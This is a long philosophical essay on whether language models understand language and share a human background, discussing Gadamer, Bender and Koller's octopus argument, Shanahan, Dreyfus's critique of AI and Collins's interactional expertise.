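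Another version of the argument draws on Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002), the German philosopher of interpretation. He thought of language as the medium in which a community shares a world and hands on a tradition. In a 2024 article, "Does Artificial Intelligence Speak Our Language?", Pinell argues from Gadamer's perspective that language models have not acquired natural language. According to Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Pinell finds that they lack groundedness in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition.

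These are not equally strong as evidence. Whether models genuinely understand is the point in dispute, so a claim that they lack genuine understanding can't serve as evidence. Durt is referring to groundedness when he contrasts context with co-text. The need for a community raises separate questions, which the sociologist Harry Collins has pursued furthest.

Gadamer adds most on the subject of tradition. He argued that understanding depends on prejudices, by which he meant judgments that people inherit before they examine anything. A trained model has inherited little else, so this part of his account seems to favour the models. But he also held that readers put these judgments at risk. Someone who reads an old text seriously may find that it unsettles what she took for granted, and she then reads the next book with slightly different judgments. A model that reads the same text in a conversation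 can discuss it well, and may even revise what it said a page earlier, but it usually starts the next conversation with the judgments it had before.

### The octopus and the chatbot

Two older arguments still shape the debate, though later events and their own authors have changed what they can establish. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A model trained only on text is given only the expressions, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it is trained on.

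They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but in time it learns to predict how one of them will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well, and when the remaining islander asks for suggestions about a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and has nothing useful to tell her. GPT-2, a model of the time, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

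The paper gives a definition and also predicts that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people always have new things to say and the system would have to memorize infinitely many replies. The prediction has held up badly. Current models give usable advice about catapults and bears by generalizing rather than looking up stored replies.

This doesn't affect the definition because, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out, systems limited to form lack understanding "by definition". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) adds that the argument alone can't be used to predict how models will do on tasks carried out entirely in language. Bender and Koller discuss a possible counterexample, a model that learns to translate accurately from separate texts in two languages. They write that this would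 seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could then say accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. They object that the octopus story assumes that what a word refers to determines its meaning, and they look for meaning in the relations between concepts instead. Bender and Koller's paper also allows a simpler reply. They say that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to execute them, but concede that unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give, would supply some of the missing connection to a learner able to interpret them. By their own standard, then, a model that has also learned from running programs has more to learn from than the octopus had.

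In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compares a man named Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering system. Both answer "Burundi" when asked which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob can check a map, ask somebody or argue the point, while BOT only supplies a likely continuation of the text. Shanahan writes that such a system "does not inhabit the world we human language-users share". Many readers took him to mean that a language model is just a word predictor and can never believe anything.

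Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as a system gains images, tools and finally a body, real or simulated. We ordinarily use the word in situations where, for example, somebody asks whether a pot is full and you walk over, look in and report back. A simple chatbot cannot do that, but an agent that opens a file to see whether it is empty, and changes its plan when it is, does something similar. If Shanahan is right, systems can share our world to different degrees, and what a system does is evidence of how much of it the system shares.

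### A borrowed background

"Only a trace" can mean that a model's background is borrowed, that the model represents a background without living in it, or that nobody can hold the model to its statements. Critics often shift between these claims, although each needs different support.

Pretraining implies almost directly that a model's background is borrowed. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain how this borrowing works in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if a faulty machine made the copy by accident, because the copy inherits its reference from the original. New sentences can inherit their meaning in the same way. Suppose a program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its collection.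 "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false, and perhaps nobody ever thought it before, but it is meaningful because its words and grammar come from sentences that people wrote. So the fact that a model produces new sentences does not prove that their meaning is its own.

Invented names are harder to explain as borrowed. An agent may create a file, make up a name for it and use the name correctly for the rest of the job. The link between that name and that file can't have come from anyone's writing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that cases of this kind are easier to explain if models have beliefs and intentions of a limited sort. Such cases are evidence of these states for anyone who takes seriously the view that having beliefs means behaving in ways that beliefs explain well. Behaviour can therefore count against the claim that everything in a model's output is borrowed, but not against the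 more modest claim that most of it is, because that claim is about the model's history.

But the modest claim is also true of people. Children get their background from others, and adults continue to borrow it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Luke, a logic student who has heard only one thing about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel did. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though he could not tell Peano apart from Gödel. Many people likewise talk about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, and rely on others who can.

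The critics answer that children borrow differently, through interaction with other people. Bender and Koller cite studies in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from short sessions with a speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months picked up a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from someone talking behind a screen. Shanahan, too, stresses that an infant acquires language from people with whom she already shares a world.

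These findings are about what children need. Models have learned grammar and many facts from exposure that would teach a toddler very little, so a different kind of learner evidently has different needs. The studies do support the narrower point that a child acquires her background while becoming somebody's daughter, playmate and pupil. Luke, too, has a logic teacher who can correct him. Mandelkern and Linzen think the real question is whether models belong to our speech community, and they leave it open.

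### Represented but not lived in

A model's training does not settle whether it lives in the background it represents. Pretraining gives a network no extra reward for relying on a background, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Later training on tasks makes some of its success depend on more than predicting the next word.

Behaviour could count against Shanahan's version of this claim, since he describes what a system would have to do, but apparently not against Durt's, because Durt will describe whatever a system receives or does as processing co-text. Defenders of the models can then object that a difference no behaviour could reveal is a matter of definition. Durt has chosen to keep the word "understanding" for creatures like us, and others may choose to use it more widely.

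The critics can reasonably answer that two things can differ in a way that no inspection of them would reveal. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out Luke's sentence about Peano. The marks could be exactly like his, but only Luke has made a mistake about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen use this example to show that the history of a word matters. Durt and colleagues add that it seemed safe to infer a human-like mind from human-like behaviour only while no computer behaved that way.

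So a hidden difference can be real. In the case of the ants, the difference is that Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Someone who holds that a model merely represents its background, whatever it does, must also say what the difference is. The model might lack conscious experience, a body, or anything at stake, but each of these needs its own argument. Without one, the objection about definitions still applies.

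Conduct matters more in Habermas's concept of the lifeworld than in Durt's account, because people show their certainties in what they do without checking. If a model's apparent certainties changed whenever someone rephrased a question, that would be evidence for the critics, while consistent answers would be some evidence against them.

### A speaker nobody can hold to its word

Monti's most distinctive contribution is to ask who guarantees that there are good reasons for a claim when a model writes it. In the 2024 paper, he answers that people have to act as the model's proxies, so those who bring its text into a discussion should disclose where it came from and be ready to defend it. He compares this with Habermas's view of animals, which take part in our dealings while we remain responsible. Responsibility for a model's text is spread out, since neither the developer nor the user has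 asserted the sentence in quite the way an author would.

When nobody takes on this role, according to Razeghi, a court or a school accepts a model's fluent reading of a text as settled without knowing which sources or values it depends on, and then can't tell what it has committed itself to. He recommends treating the output as a candidate reading that a person still has to adopt.

Training on text does not make this lack of answerability inevitable. It depends on whether the system, once trained, keeps track of what it has said and can make amends, and on whether anyone would accept them. Behaviour therefore matters to some extent. A model that could show which sources lay behind a statement, or that kept a promise made in an earlier conversation, would be easier to hold to its word. In the 2026 paper, Monti welcomes the idea of models showing their sources, but he thinks it would only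 narrow the gap, because people who explain themselves can refer to their own experiences.

Answerability is also a status that others grant, and it is possible to have a background without being answerable, or the reverse. Nobody holds a two-year-old to a promise, but she already lives in a lifeworld, among people who treat her as someone who will one day have to keep her promises. A company is legally answerable for what it publishes, though it did not acquire a background by growing up. The fact that nobody can hold a model to its word is therefore weak evidence about whether it has a background. Still, the claim is hard to dispute as a description of present practice. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal, she can complain to the firm that runs it or to the adviser who passed the answer on, but the chatbot owes her nothing and has no reputation with her to lose.

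## Dreyfus's case that the background is bodily know-how

Durt's point that things matter to a child before she has any words is part of an argument much older than language models. Its best-known defender was the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017). He spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that wanted a philosopher's view of its work on thinking machines. His report compared artificial intelligence to alchemy, and he kept criticizing the field for more than forty years. At first he was writing about programs that followed hand-written rules, but he based his criticism on a theory of what people rely on when they understand anything, which is also the subject of Habermas's account of background knowledge. Dreyfus thought that this background consists of skills, which people have because they have bodies and needs.

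### The regress of rules

Dreyfus developed the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and was still revising it twenty years later in the new edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). Its main line has seven steps:

1. A fact or a rule helps someone only if it bears on the situation she is in.
2. Whether it bears on her situation depends on the context, which includes what else is going on and what she is trying to do.
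3. A system that has only facts and rules must therefore use further facts and rules to work out what the context is.
4. These also apply in some contexts and not in others, so the system needs still more of them to choose correctly, and so on without end.
5. People recognize contexts all the time, usually at once. So they must have something other than facts and rules that stops the regress.
6. What stops it is that people are already involved in a situation. Their skills, needs and bodies make some things stand out and leave the rest unnoticed.
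7. Skills, needs and bodily capacities are not beliefs. So the background is not a store of beliefs, and nobody can write it down.

Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, illustrates the regress with the word "hot". A program might have one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means spicy. To choose between them, it needs a third rule, perhaps that "hot" means spicy when the text is about a peppery dish. But in a story about a Mexican stew, the stew may be too hot to serve because it has just come off the stove. The program now needs a rule for exceptions, and that rule will have exceptions too. Searle's example of the cat on the mat leads to a similar regress of assumptions.

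Practical problems are harder still, because the goal can change while someone is working on them. Brey imagines a driver who has locked her keys in the car. She may want the keys, or to be able to drive, or just to get home, and which matters most depends partly on whether a friend can bring the spare set. A wire coat hanger in the street becomes relevant only when she notices that a car window is slightly open. Nobody could have given her a complete list of the relevant facts beforehand, because she finds out what is relevant by trying to solve the problem.

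These examples strongly support the first five steps but not the sixth, because something other than a body could stop the regress. Dreyfus therefore needed a separate account of how people stop it.

### Skills, needs and a body

He took much of that account from Martin Heidegger, who denied that people first encounter neutral objects and then assign uses to them. In Brey's version of Heidegger's example, a carpenter at work sees the hammer beside her as something to drive nails with. If an intruder came in, she would see it as a weapon. She doesn't have to work out either use from a list of the hammer's properties.

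In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart use Heidegger to distinguish a universe from a world. A universe is a set of related facts. A world, such as the world of business or the theatre, is an organized whole of objects, purposes, skills and practices in which what people do makes sense. Around 1970, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote programs for "microworlds", including one that moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands. They hoped to make these domains more realistic and eventually join them. The Dreyfuses argue that everyday life can't be assembled from such domains, because a domain like the theatre makes sense only to people who already know their way around everyday life.

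Dreyfus takes his emphasis on the body from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, he repeats Merleau-Ponty's example of mountains, which are tall for creatures like us. Which slopes are passable depends on what our bodies can do, not on anything we decide. Elsewhere Dreyfus explains two of Merleau-Ponty's terms. The "intentional arc" is the close connection between a person and her world. As she acquires a skill, she stores it as a readiness to respond to what situations call for, rather than as a mental representation. "Maximal grip" is the body's tendency to respond in ways that bring the situation closer to what feels right. For example, a gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until she can take it in, usually without thinking about the distance.

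Stuart Dreyfus added a description of how people learn. A beginner at chess follows rules about controlling the centre and counting the value of pieces. With experience she notices features that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. Later she sets goals and looks at the board in terms of them. Eventually she sees what a position is leading to, and if she becomes a grandmaster, the right move usually just occurs to her. The brothers deny that the beginner's rules must still be at work in the expert's mind. Dreyfus compares that assumption to concluding that anyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

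Their critics objected that this describes only how expertise feels, and that the expert's brain might still be applying rules unconsciously. Dreyfus had no good reply for some time. He and Stuart suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and match new ones against them, but he later admitted that this was vague and that nobody had found anything like it in the brain. The stages are therefore weak evidence about how the brain produces expertise. They do show that a person's ability to state the rules is a poor measure of her skill, since a beginner can often state them better than a master.

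### A background of beliefs or of practices

In a 1980 article, "Holism and Hermeneutics", Dreyfus used the term theoretical holism for the view that understanding any one thing depends on a whole background, and that this background is made of beliefs. In *Being-in-the-World*, his 1991 commentary on Heidegger, he traces this view to Plato's idea that whatever people do sensibly rests on an implicit theory. Descartes and Husserl added that the mind represents the theory. A theoretical holist will therefore look for tacit beliefs behind any practice that contains knowledge, and for tacit rules if the practice is a skill.

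Dreyfus defended practical holism instead. As *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus’s Background Knowledge* (2025) quotes him, the background consists of "habits and customs, embodied in the sort of subtle skills" that people show in dealing with one another and with things. One example is how far apart people stand when they talk. A theoretical holist would say that each of them has an unconscious belief about the correct distance, with adjustments for friends, strangers, noise and crowded lifts. A practical holist would say that someone standing too close feels uneasy and moves back until the feeling stops. She learned to do this from other people doing it, and she doesn't need a belief about distance to do it.

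The practical holist can accept that people sometimes have theories. Physicists depend on skills that they could not fully describe, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that the laws physicists discover do not refer to those skills. Everyday knowledge of how things behave may be different. A child who has spent years playing with water, sand and blocks may simply have learned to recognize typical cases and respond to them. If so, there may be no theory of everyday physics to discover. Gehrman and Schwenkler summarize Dreyfus as holding that theorizing is one kind of doing and depends on the other kinds.

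On this account, writing can capture less of the background than the theoretical holist hopes. Dreyfus says in the same commentary that Heidegger can only point out background practices to people who already share them, and could not spell them out for any rational being or for a computer. This agrees with Habermas's later view that the background does not consist of unspoken statements. But a network does not need anyone to spell the practices out. It may learn from novels when one character is likely to step back from another, even though it has never felt uneasy about standing too close to someone.

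Searle, who taught with Dreyfus at Berkeley, also denied that the background is made of representations. He described it as a set of mental capacities that represent nothing themselves but make representing possible. According to Masís, in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, this agreement led to joint seminars, until Dreyfus began to argue that Searle was unknowingly following Husserl. Searle disliked the comparison, and the exchange became bitter.

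Searle and Dreyfus disagreed mainly about ordinary action. Searle held that when people act intentionally, their intentions represent what would count as success. Dreyfus thought that someone absorbed in a familiar activity usually has no such representation and responds directly to what the situation calls for. Searle answered that he was analysing the logical structure of action, whereas Dreyfus was describing how it feels. If Searle is right, the two were partly answering different questions. *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* reports that Searle connected the background with the structure of the brain, while Dreyfus located it in people's involvement with their surroundings. The disagreement matters for machines because only Dreyfus makes the body's dealings with the world part of the background.

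### From Cyc to neural networks

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a ten-year project to do what Dreyfus thought hopeless. The system, Cyc, was to contain more than a million hand-coded assertions covering most of the general knowledge people need in order to understand one another. Brey gives two examples: people normally wear underwear, and unsupported objects fall. In 2001, when Brey was writing, the completed knowledge base was on sale for uses such as database search and speech recognition, which he thought it might improve. But nobody still expected it to solve machine translation, as it should have if it had matched human common sense.

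Cyc's failure to do so supports Dreyfus's case but does not prove that a larger or better-organized collection would also have failed. Dreyfus himself wrote in 1992 that nobody had shown the rule-based approach to be impossible. He judged that it had reached a dead end, after its supporters were unable to extend its early successes in narrow areas.

Part of Dreyfus's argument does not apply to learned networks. The regress arises for a system that has to consult one rule to find out whether another applies, and a trained network does not do this. When a language model processes a sentence about a stew that is too hot to serve, the surrounding words jointly affect the result through the network's weights. The computer follows exact instructions for multiplying and adding, but these are not rules about stews. Current models seldom have trouble with such sentences. So Dreyfus was right that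 something other than stated facts and rules has to stop the regress, and a trained network can do this. That does not refute his claim that people stop it with their bodies and needs, and that a system without these will not share their sense of what is relevant.

Dreyfus was pleased when neural networks returned in the 1980s. Critics had always asked what could produce intelligent behaviour if not symbols and rules, and he could now point to networks, a much better answer than holograms. Networks learn from examples how to respond to situations, without anyone supplying rules that relate the features of those situations.

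Dreyfus still doubted that neural networks would acquire common sense, and he and Stuart Dreyfus explained why in their 1988 article. A network has to generalize from its examples to further cases of the same type, but the examples don't determine what counts as the same type. Someone who has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 might write 16, because each number is double the last, or 14, because the gaps are growing by two. People tend to agree about which answer is natural, but the numbers don't guarantee that a network will generalize the same way. Its designers can restrict it to generalizations they consider reasonable, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that the network then displays its designers' intelligence and will be unable to handle contexts they did not foresee.

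They suggest that a network may need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain to generalize as we do. To learn this from its own experience, without a trainer specifying the right associations, it must also share our sense of which responses are appropriate. That would require needs, desires and emotions like ours, and a humanlike body that moves as ours do and can be injured.

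This has not held up well as a prediction. Language models have no such body, yet they usually generalize in ways that people find reasonable, including in contexts nobody planned for. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus considered only a network that learns from its own experience and one whose trainer decides what it should learn. Pretraining fits neither case, because the model learns from the writing of a great many people, all of whom had needs and bodies, and whose sense of what was relevant influenced every sentence they wrote. The 1988 argument doesn't cover a learner that picks up this sense from other people's responses. Dreyfus could say that such a learner only copies our sense of relevance, but he would need an argument other than the one about generalization.

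In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) argued that several researchers who had tried to build systems on Heidegger's ideas had still kept too many representations. Someone absorbed in leaving a room, he wrote, does not experience the door as a door but is simply on her way out. He saw more promise in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who modelled the brain as part of an animal that moves about to satisfy its needs. But he concluded that a program that found the same things significant as we do would need a model of such a brain and of a body very much like ours, with our pleasures and pains and our cultural background. This requirement had hardly changed in nearly twenty years. Dreyfus died in 2017, before language models gave people reason to question whether it was too strict.

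### Whose body, and whose skill

Dreyfus did not think that only living things could be intelligent. In his 1972 book, he wrote that an artificial agent with a body could in principle be built from components sufficiently like those of a human being. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, in his preface to the book, took its lesson to be that digital computers are limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body".

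Brey finds it unclear why the lack of a body should matter so much. Dreyfus might mean that nobody can be intelligent without a body. This is plausible for skills such as catching a ball, which may depend on the muscles and senses as well as the brain. It is much less plausible for abstract thought, because people who become paralysed can still reason and calculate. Dreyfus might instead mean that intelligence can develop only with the help of a body. Brey thinks Dreyfus leans towards this second claim, which is more plausible. Children's first words are about things they can see and handle, and they first use numbers to count objects. Reasoning may grow out of abilities they developed by grasping, sorting and moving things.

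If a body is needed only to develop know-how, a text-trained model is hard to classify. Bodies certainly helped form the background it draws on, but those bodies belonged to the people who wrote its training text. Dreyfus assumed that anyone who has a skill must have gone through the training themselves, as chess grandmasters do.

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, question this assumption by looking at chess. Dreyfus accepted that computers could in principle play chess, which has exact rules, but doubted that they could play it well in practice. There were far too many possible continuations to search them all, and nobody knew of a mathematical shortcut. That left rules of thumb for picking out promising moves, and he argued that experts could never put what they know into such rules.

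Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on enormous amounts of calculation, but Martin and Williams emphasize its library of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had occurred before, the program looked up which moves people had played, how often, how strong the players were and how the games had ended. It gave a bonus to moves with a good record, and sometimes played one without calculating. No expert had told the programmers why those moves were good, and perhaps no expert could have. Martin and Williams call this record of skilled play a "sedimentation" of human intelligence.

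Dreyfus had not considered this option. He reasoned that because experts cannot state their know-how, machines could not use it, and Deep Blue's library shows that this inference fails. Martin and Williams think that ChatGPT works in a similar way on a much larger scale. They describe it as part of an "extended-mind cyborg", a joint system that can do things neither people nor the machine could do alone. People contribute the training text and the prompts. Their remark that deductive logic is not ChatGPT's strongest suit is out of date, but Martin and Williams's argument doesn't depend on it.

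Chess is a favourable case, however, because the written record of a game contains every move and nothing else affects who wins. A recipe or the transcript of a quarrel leaves out far more of what the people involved were responding to, such as the smell of the onions or a change in somebody's voice. Experiments with sensory knowledge and with robots now test how much bodily skill people's descriptions preserve. Deep Blue's library helped only with positions that had already occurred, whereas a language model has to apply what it learned to new ones. The model's play is therefore more like a skill than Deep Blue's lookup was, but it does not show that anything is at stake for the model when it gets a move wrong.

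Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), apply Dreyfus's arguments to hybrid systems, which combine learned networks with hand-written knowledge. They find that these systems have come closer to proving him wrong about common sense but have not quite done it. A voice assistant can take the user's location into account when answering a question about traffic. A self-driving car that has to choose between hitting a person and hitting a pole will generally hit the pole. But Schuering and Schmid say the car only appears to reason ethically, because its developers had to build in the choice. They describe the abilities of today's systems as almost those of an impostor.

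That may be fair to a car with a fixed rule, but it is harder to extend to a model whose developers never wrote a rule for the case. Schuering and Schmid also concede that common sense has no agreed definition, and that people who seem to be reasoning morally may sometimes be applying rules they were taught. They attribute Dreyfus's continuing relevance partly to how many interpretations his statements allow. This is a reason for caution about their verdict, because if nobody has settled what would disprove a claim, one can always say that a system has not disproved it.

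### The body or the conversation

Habermas also includes know-how in the background, as his lever example shows. But in *On the Pragmatics of Communication* he puts the speakers' shared situation, rather than the body, at the centre of the lifeworld. This fits his objection to Husserl, because a body belongs to one person, and a philosopher who starts from it still has to explain how several people come to share a world.

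Dreyfus has a reasonable answer, at least in his earlier work. A carpenter learns to use a hammer from other people, and her skill belongs to a network of tools, purposes and roles that she shares with customers and apprentices. He and Stuart say that such skills are part of our socialization. So neither philosopher thinks the background is private, but they disagree about what a person needs in order to share it.

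Suppose a man who is cooking types "Is this too hot?" to a chatbot. On Dreyfus's account, the chatbot has never burned its tongue or had to get dinner on the table, so nothing about a pan can matter to it, and a photograph of the pan would not change that. Habermas's account suggests a more ordinary difficulty, that the man and the chatbot do not share a situation that includes the pan. A friend on the telephone would have the same problem and would ask what he was making. A chatbot can also ask, or look at a photograph.

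This does not make the chatbot a member of the man's lifeworld, because Habermas also expects a conversation partner to have practical abilities and to make claims and answer for them. But the two accounts differ on how much conversation can show about a system that only talks. If the background is mainly bodily, as Dreyfus argues, talking well is very little evidence that a system has it, since people build talk on a background they acquired in other ways. Habermas's account centres on the shared situation, so how a system handles conversation is direct evidence of at least part of what matters.

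*A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* also objects to treating language as something built on top of bodily know-how. It notes that Dreyfus's emphasis shifted. In 1980 he gave priority to customs and cultural practices. In *Retrieving Realism* (2015), written with the philosopher Charles Taylor, he distinguished "life meanings", which people have as living bodies and partly share with animals, from the "human meanings" that belong to language and culture. He now used the word "primordial" for the contact people have with the world before they form any statements about it. The paper replies that wordless dealings with the world could not give anyone a human understanding of it, because children have to learn language and practical skill together.

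Its evidence comes from three children who grew up with little or no language. Victor of Aveyron, who was found in a French forest in 1797, learned to say only two expressions despite a doctor's long efforts. Genie lived in a small closed room from the age of 20 months until researchers found her at 13. Oksana Malaya, a Ukrainian girl, lived with dogs for about four and a half years until the authorities found her at seven and a half. The two girls learned to communicate to some extent, but all three children had lasting difficulties with language and understanding.

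These cases cannot isolate the effect of language, because the children had also gone without company and care, and Genie's parents had abused her. Victor had kept himself alive in a forest, which takes a good deal of the practical skill that Dreyfus had in mind. The cases do suggest that such skill is not enough for the background that people in a society share. Dreyfus could have agreed in 1980, since a child alone in a forest learns no customs. The paper puts practical and linguistic abilities on the same level, so on its account a system with only linguistic abilities would also be missing something. Harry Collins, another of Dreyfus's critics, is more optimistic about a system that only talks, because he thinks that people get much of what Dreyfus credits to the body from talk within a community.

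## Collins's case that the background comes from talk within a community

The British sociologist Harry Collins spent about 45 years among the physicists who built detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. He never did the physics himself, but he learned to talk about it well enough to argue with them. This experience influenced his answer to Dreyfus. Collins agrees that something other than rules has to stop the regress, but he thinks people acquire it mainly by joining in a community's talk, which takes very little of a body.

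### Lions, chairs and Madeleine

In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Collins (1996) objected that Dreyfus attributes to each individual what is true only of the group. Both men had discussed Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus thought the reason was the lion's body. A lion's knees do not bend as ours do, so lions would have no concept of a chair. Collins agreed about lions that live among lions, but he thought that a cub able to converse could grow up among people and learn to recognize and talk about chairs, though it could never sit on one. On this view, as Collins and Evans (2015) explain in *Expertise Revisited I*, the bodies and activities of a community shape its language, but an individual with a different body can still learn that language.

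Collins's human example was Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she spoke fluently and had learned a great deal from books people read to her. Lenat, the founder of Cyc, had cited her as proof that intelligence does not need a body like ours. Collins accepted this but still denied that computers could be intelligent, because nobody could bring them up in a society.

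Dreyfus replied that Madeleine is nothing like a computer. She has feelings, a body with an inside and an outside that moves around in the world, and long practice in dealing with people. She can therefore imagine much of what others do, and this may have allowed her to acquire common sense from books. He quoted Sacks's remark that other people's images, conveyed by language, filled her imagination. That remark supports Collins's view at least as well. The case can't show how much Madeleine's body contributed, because she always had one. Collins and Evans also concede that Sacks's account is not a reliable source on this question, since he wrote it for another purpose.

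Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) narrowed their disagreement in *Interactional expertise and embodiment*. The philosopher Evan Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had proved less about the body's irrelevance than he had thought, but replied that Selinger's argument required only a vestigial body. Dreyfus granted that both had a point but still held that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

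Dreyfus wrote that someone who has mastered the way surgeons talk still does not understand surgery unless he can tell thousands of cuts apart and judge which is appropriate. Collins (2007), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, answered that a person could speak fluently about the value and purpose of all those cuts without being able to distinguish them by sight. The two mean different things by "understanding". Collins tests it in conversation, though he agrees that nobody learns to operate or ride a bicycle by talking. The dispute goes beyond the meaning of the word, because managers of large scientific projects make technical decisions about work they cannot do themselves, and Collins thinks they can judge as well as the specialists.

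Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, revised part of his case. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, as babies do, but never learn to talk, so he concluded that a learner needs a brain not too different from the ones that evolved along with human bodies and speech. Madeleine had such a brain and computers do not, so he called his earlier agreement with Lenat over-hasty. He also allowed that a learner might need a "generalized body", with a sense of up and down, front and back, and the pull of gravity, though he thought nobody had yet shown this. Language models have since become fluent without the evolutionary history or the senses, so neither can be a condition of fluency. Their fluency does not settle whether they understand what they talk about as well as Madeleine did.

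### A laser, a bicycle and the traffic

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words. Collins distinguishes three kinds, according to why the knowledge remains unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken only because of who has talked to whom and what they have thought to mention. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate it with the early days of the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser. Scientists who tried to build one from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor, a component about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that had a working laser tended to copy that group and mount the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This shortened the connecting lead and so reduced its inductance, which is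 its resistance to sudden changes in current. Scientists could copy the arrangement without knowing anything about inductance. Later the explanation became widely known, and people could write it down.

Somatic tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Cyclists cannot balance by following instructions because a bicycle falls too fast. But Collins (2008) suggests in *The New Orthodoxy* that on an asteroid with very weak gravity, the bicycle would fall so slowly that a rider could follow written rules, much as people do when assembling flat-pack furniture. Engineers have also built machines that balance on a bicycle using gyroscopes and feedback. Collins concludes that we cannot judge what a machine could do from the difficulty of describing how we balance, which reflects human limits.

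Riding in traffic, by contrast, depends on conventions that differ between China and America, and Collins thinks people can learn them only by being part of the society. He calls this collective tacit knowledge. It comes closest to Habermas's background, since it belongs to a group and individuals acquire it by joining. Collins wrote in 2008 that no machine then foreseeable could grasp it. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic, so either he was too pessimistic about machines or he overestimated how much a road user needs to know about a society.

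### Talking like a physicist

In the late 1990s Collins noticed that he was taking part in the physicists' technical arguments, and he called this ability interactional expertise. A person who has it is fluent in a field's language and understands its practices through immersion in talk, without being able to carry them out. In 2000, for instance, he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, about whether the physicists knew enough about noise to build their big detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required sensitivity to tiny movements, and that the new machines only had to do the same over a longer distance. Collins supplied the figures, 40 metres compared to 4,000, and Barish agreed.

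Collins argues that the physicists themselves depend on interactional expertise. Each can do the practical work of only one specialism, or perhaps two, and coordinates with everyone else through a common language that has absorbed what all the specialists know from practice. He summarizes this by saying that language contains practice. However, a group that only talked could not have developed the language, and Collins and Evans suspect that an outsider's command of it would decline without regular contact with people who do the work.

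Collins has tested these claims with imitation games, in which a judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell which of them belongs to a group. Judges could not tell colour-blind people pretending to have normal colour vision from people who had it, which Collins attributes to the pretenders' lifetime among people who talk about colours. He himself passed as a gravitational-wave physicist when real ones asked the questions. He and Evans then tested blind people, expecting to find the point at which talk was no longer enough, and were surprised not to find it.

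Collins and Evans call the general claim the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that someone who has only learned to talk about a field can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a full practitioner in any test that involves language alone. They offer it as a bold conjecture that may be wrong. It is hard to test because a person may fail from too little exposure to the talk, or pass because they learned from something besides talk.

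The results are good evidence that talk can fill a gap in someone's experience, but weaker evidence that it could supply a whole background, because everyone who passed had an ordinary human upbringing. A colour-blind woman has handled ripe and unripe fruit even if she cannot see the difference in colour. Collins points out that an outsider learning physicists' talk already speaks the everyday language that surrounds it. A model has to learn both the everyday language and the physics from the same collection of text.

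### A reader with no childhood

Collins long expected machines to fail at conversation. In 2007 he wrote that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person, unless someone found a way to embed it in social life. He suggested using editing as the test, and gave as an example a sentence saying that his spell-checker would correct "weerd processor" but not "world processor". A good editor would leave both mistakes alone because the sentence is about them, and Collins thought a machine would need to be part of society to do the same.

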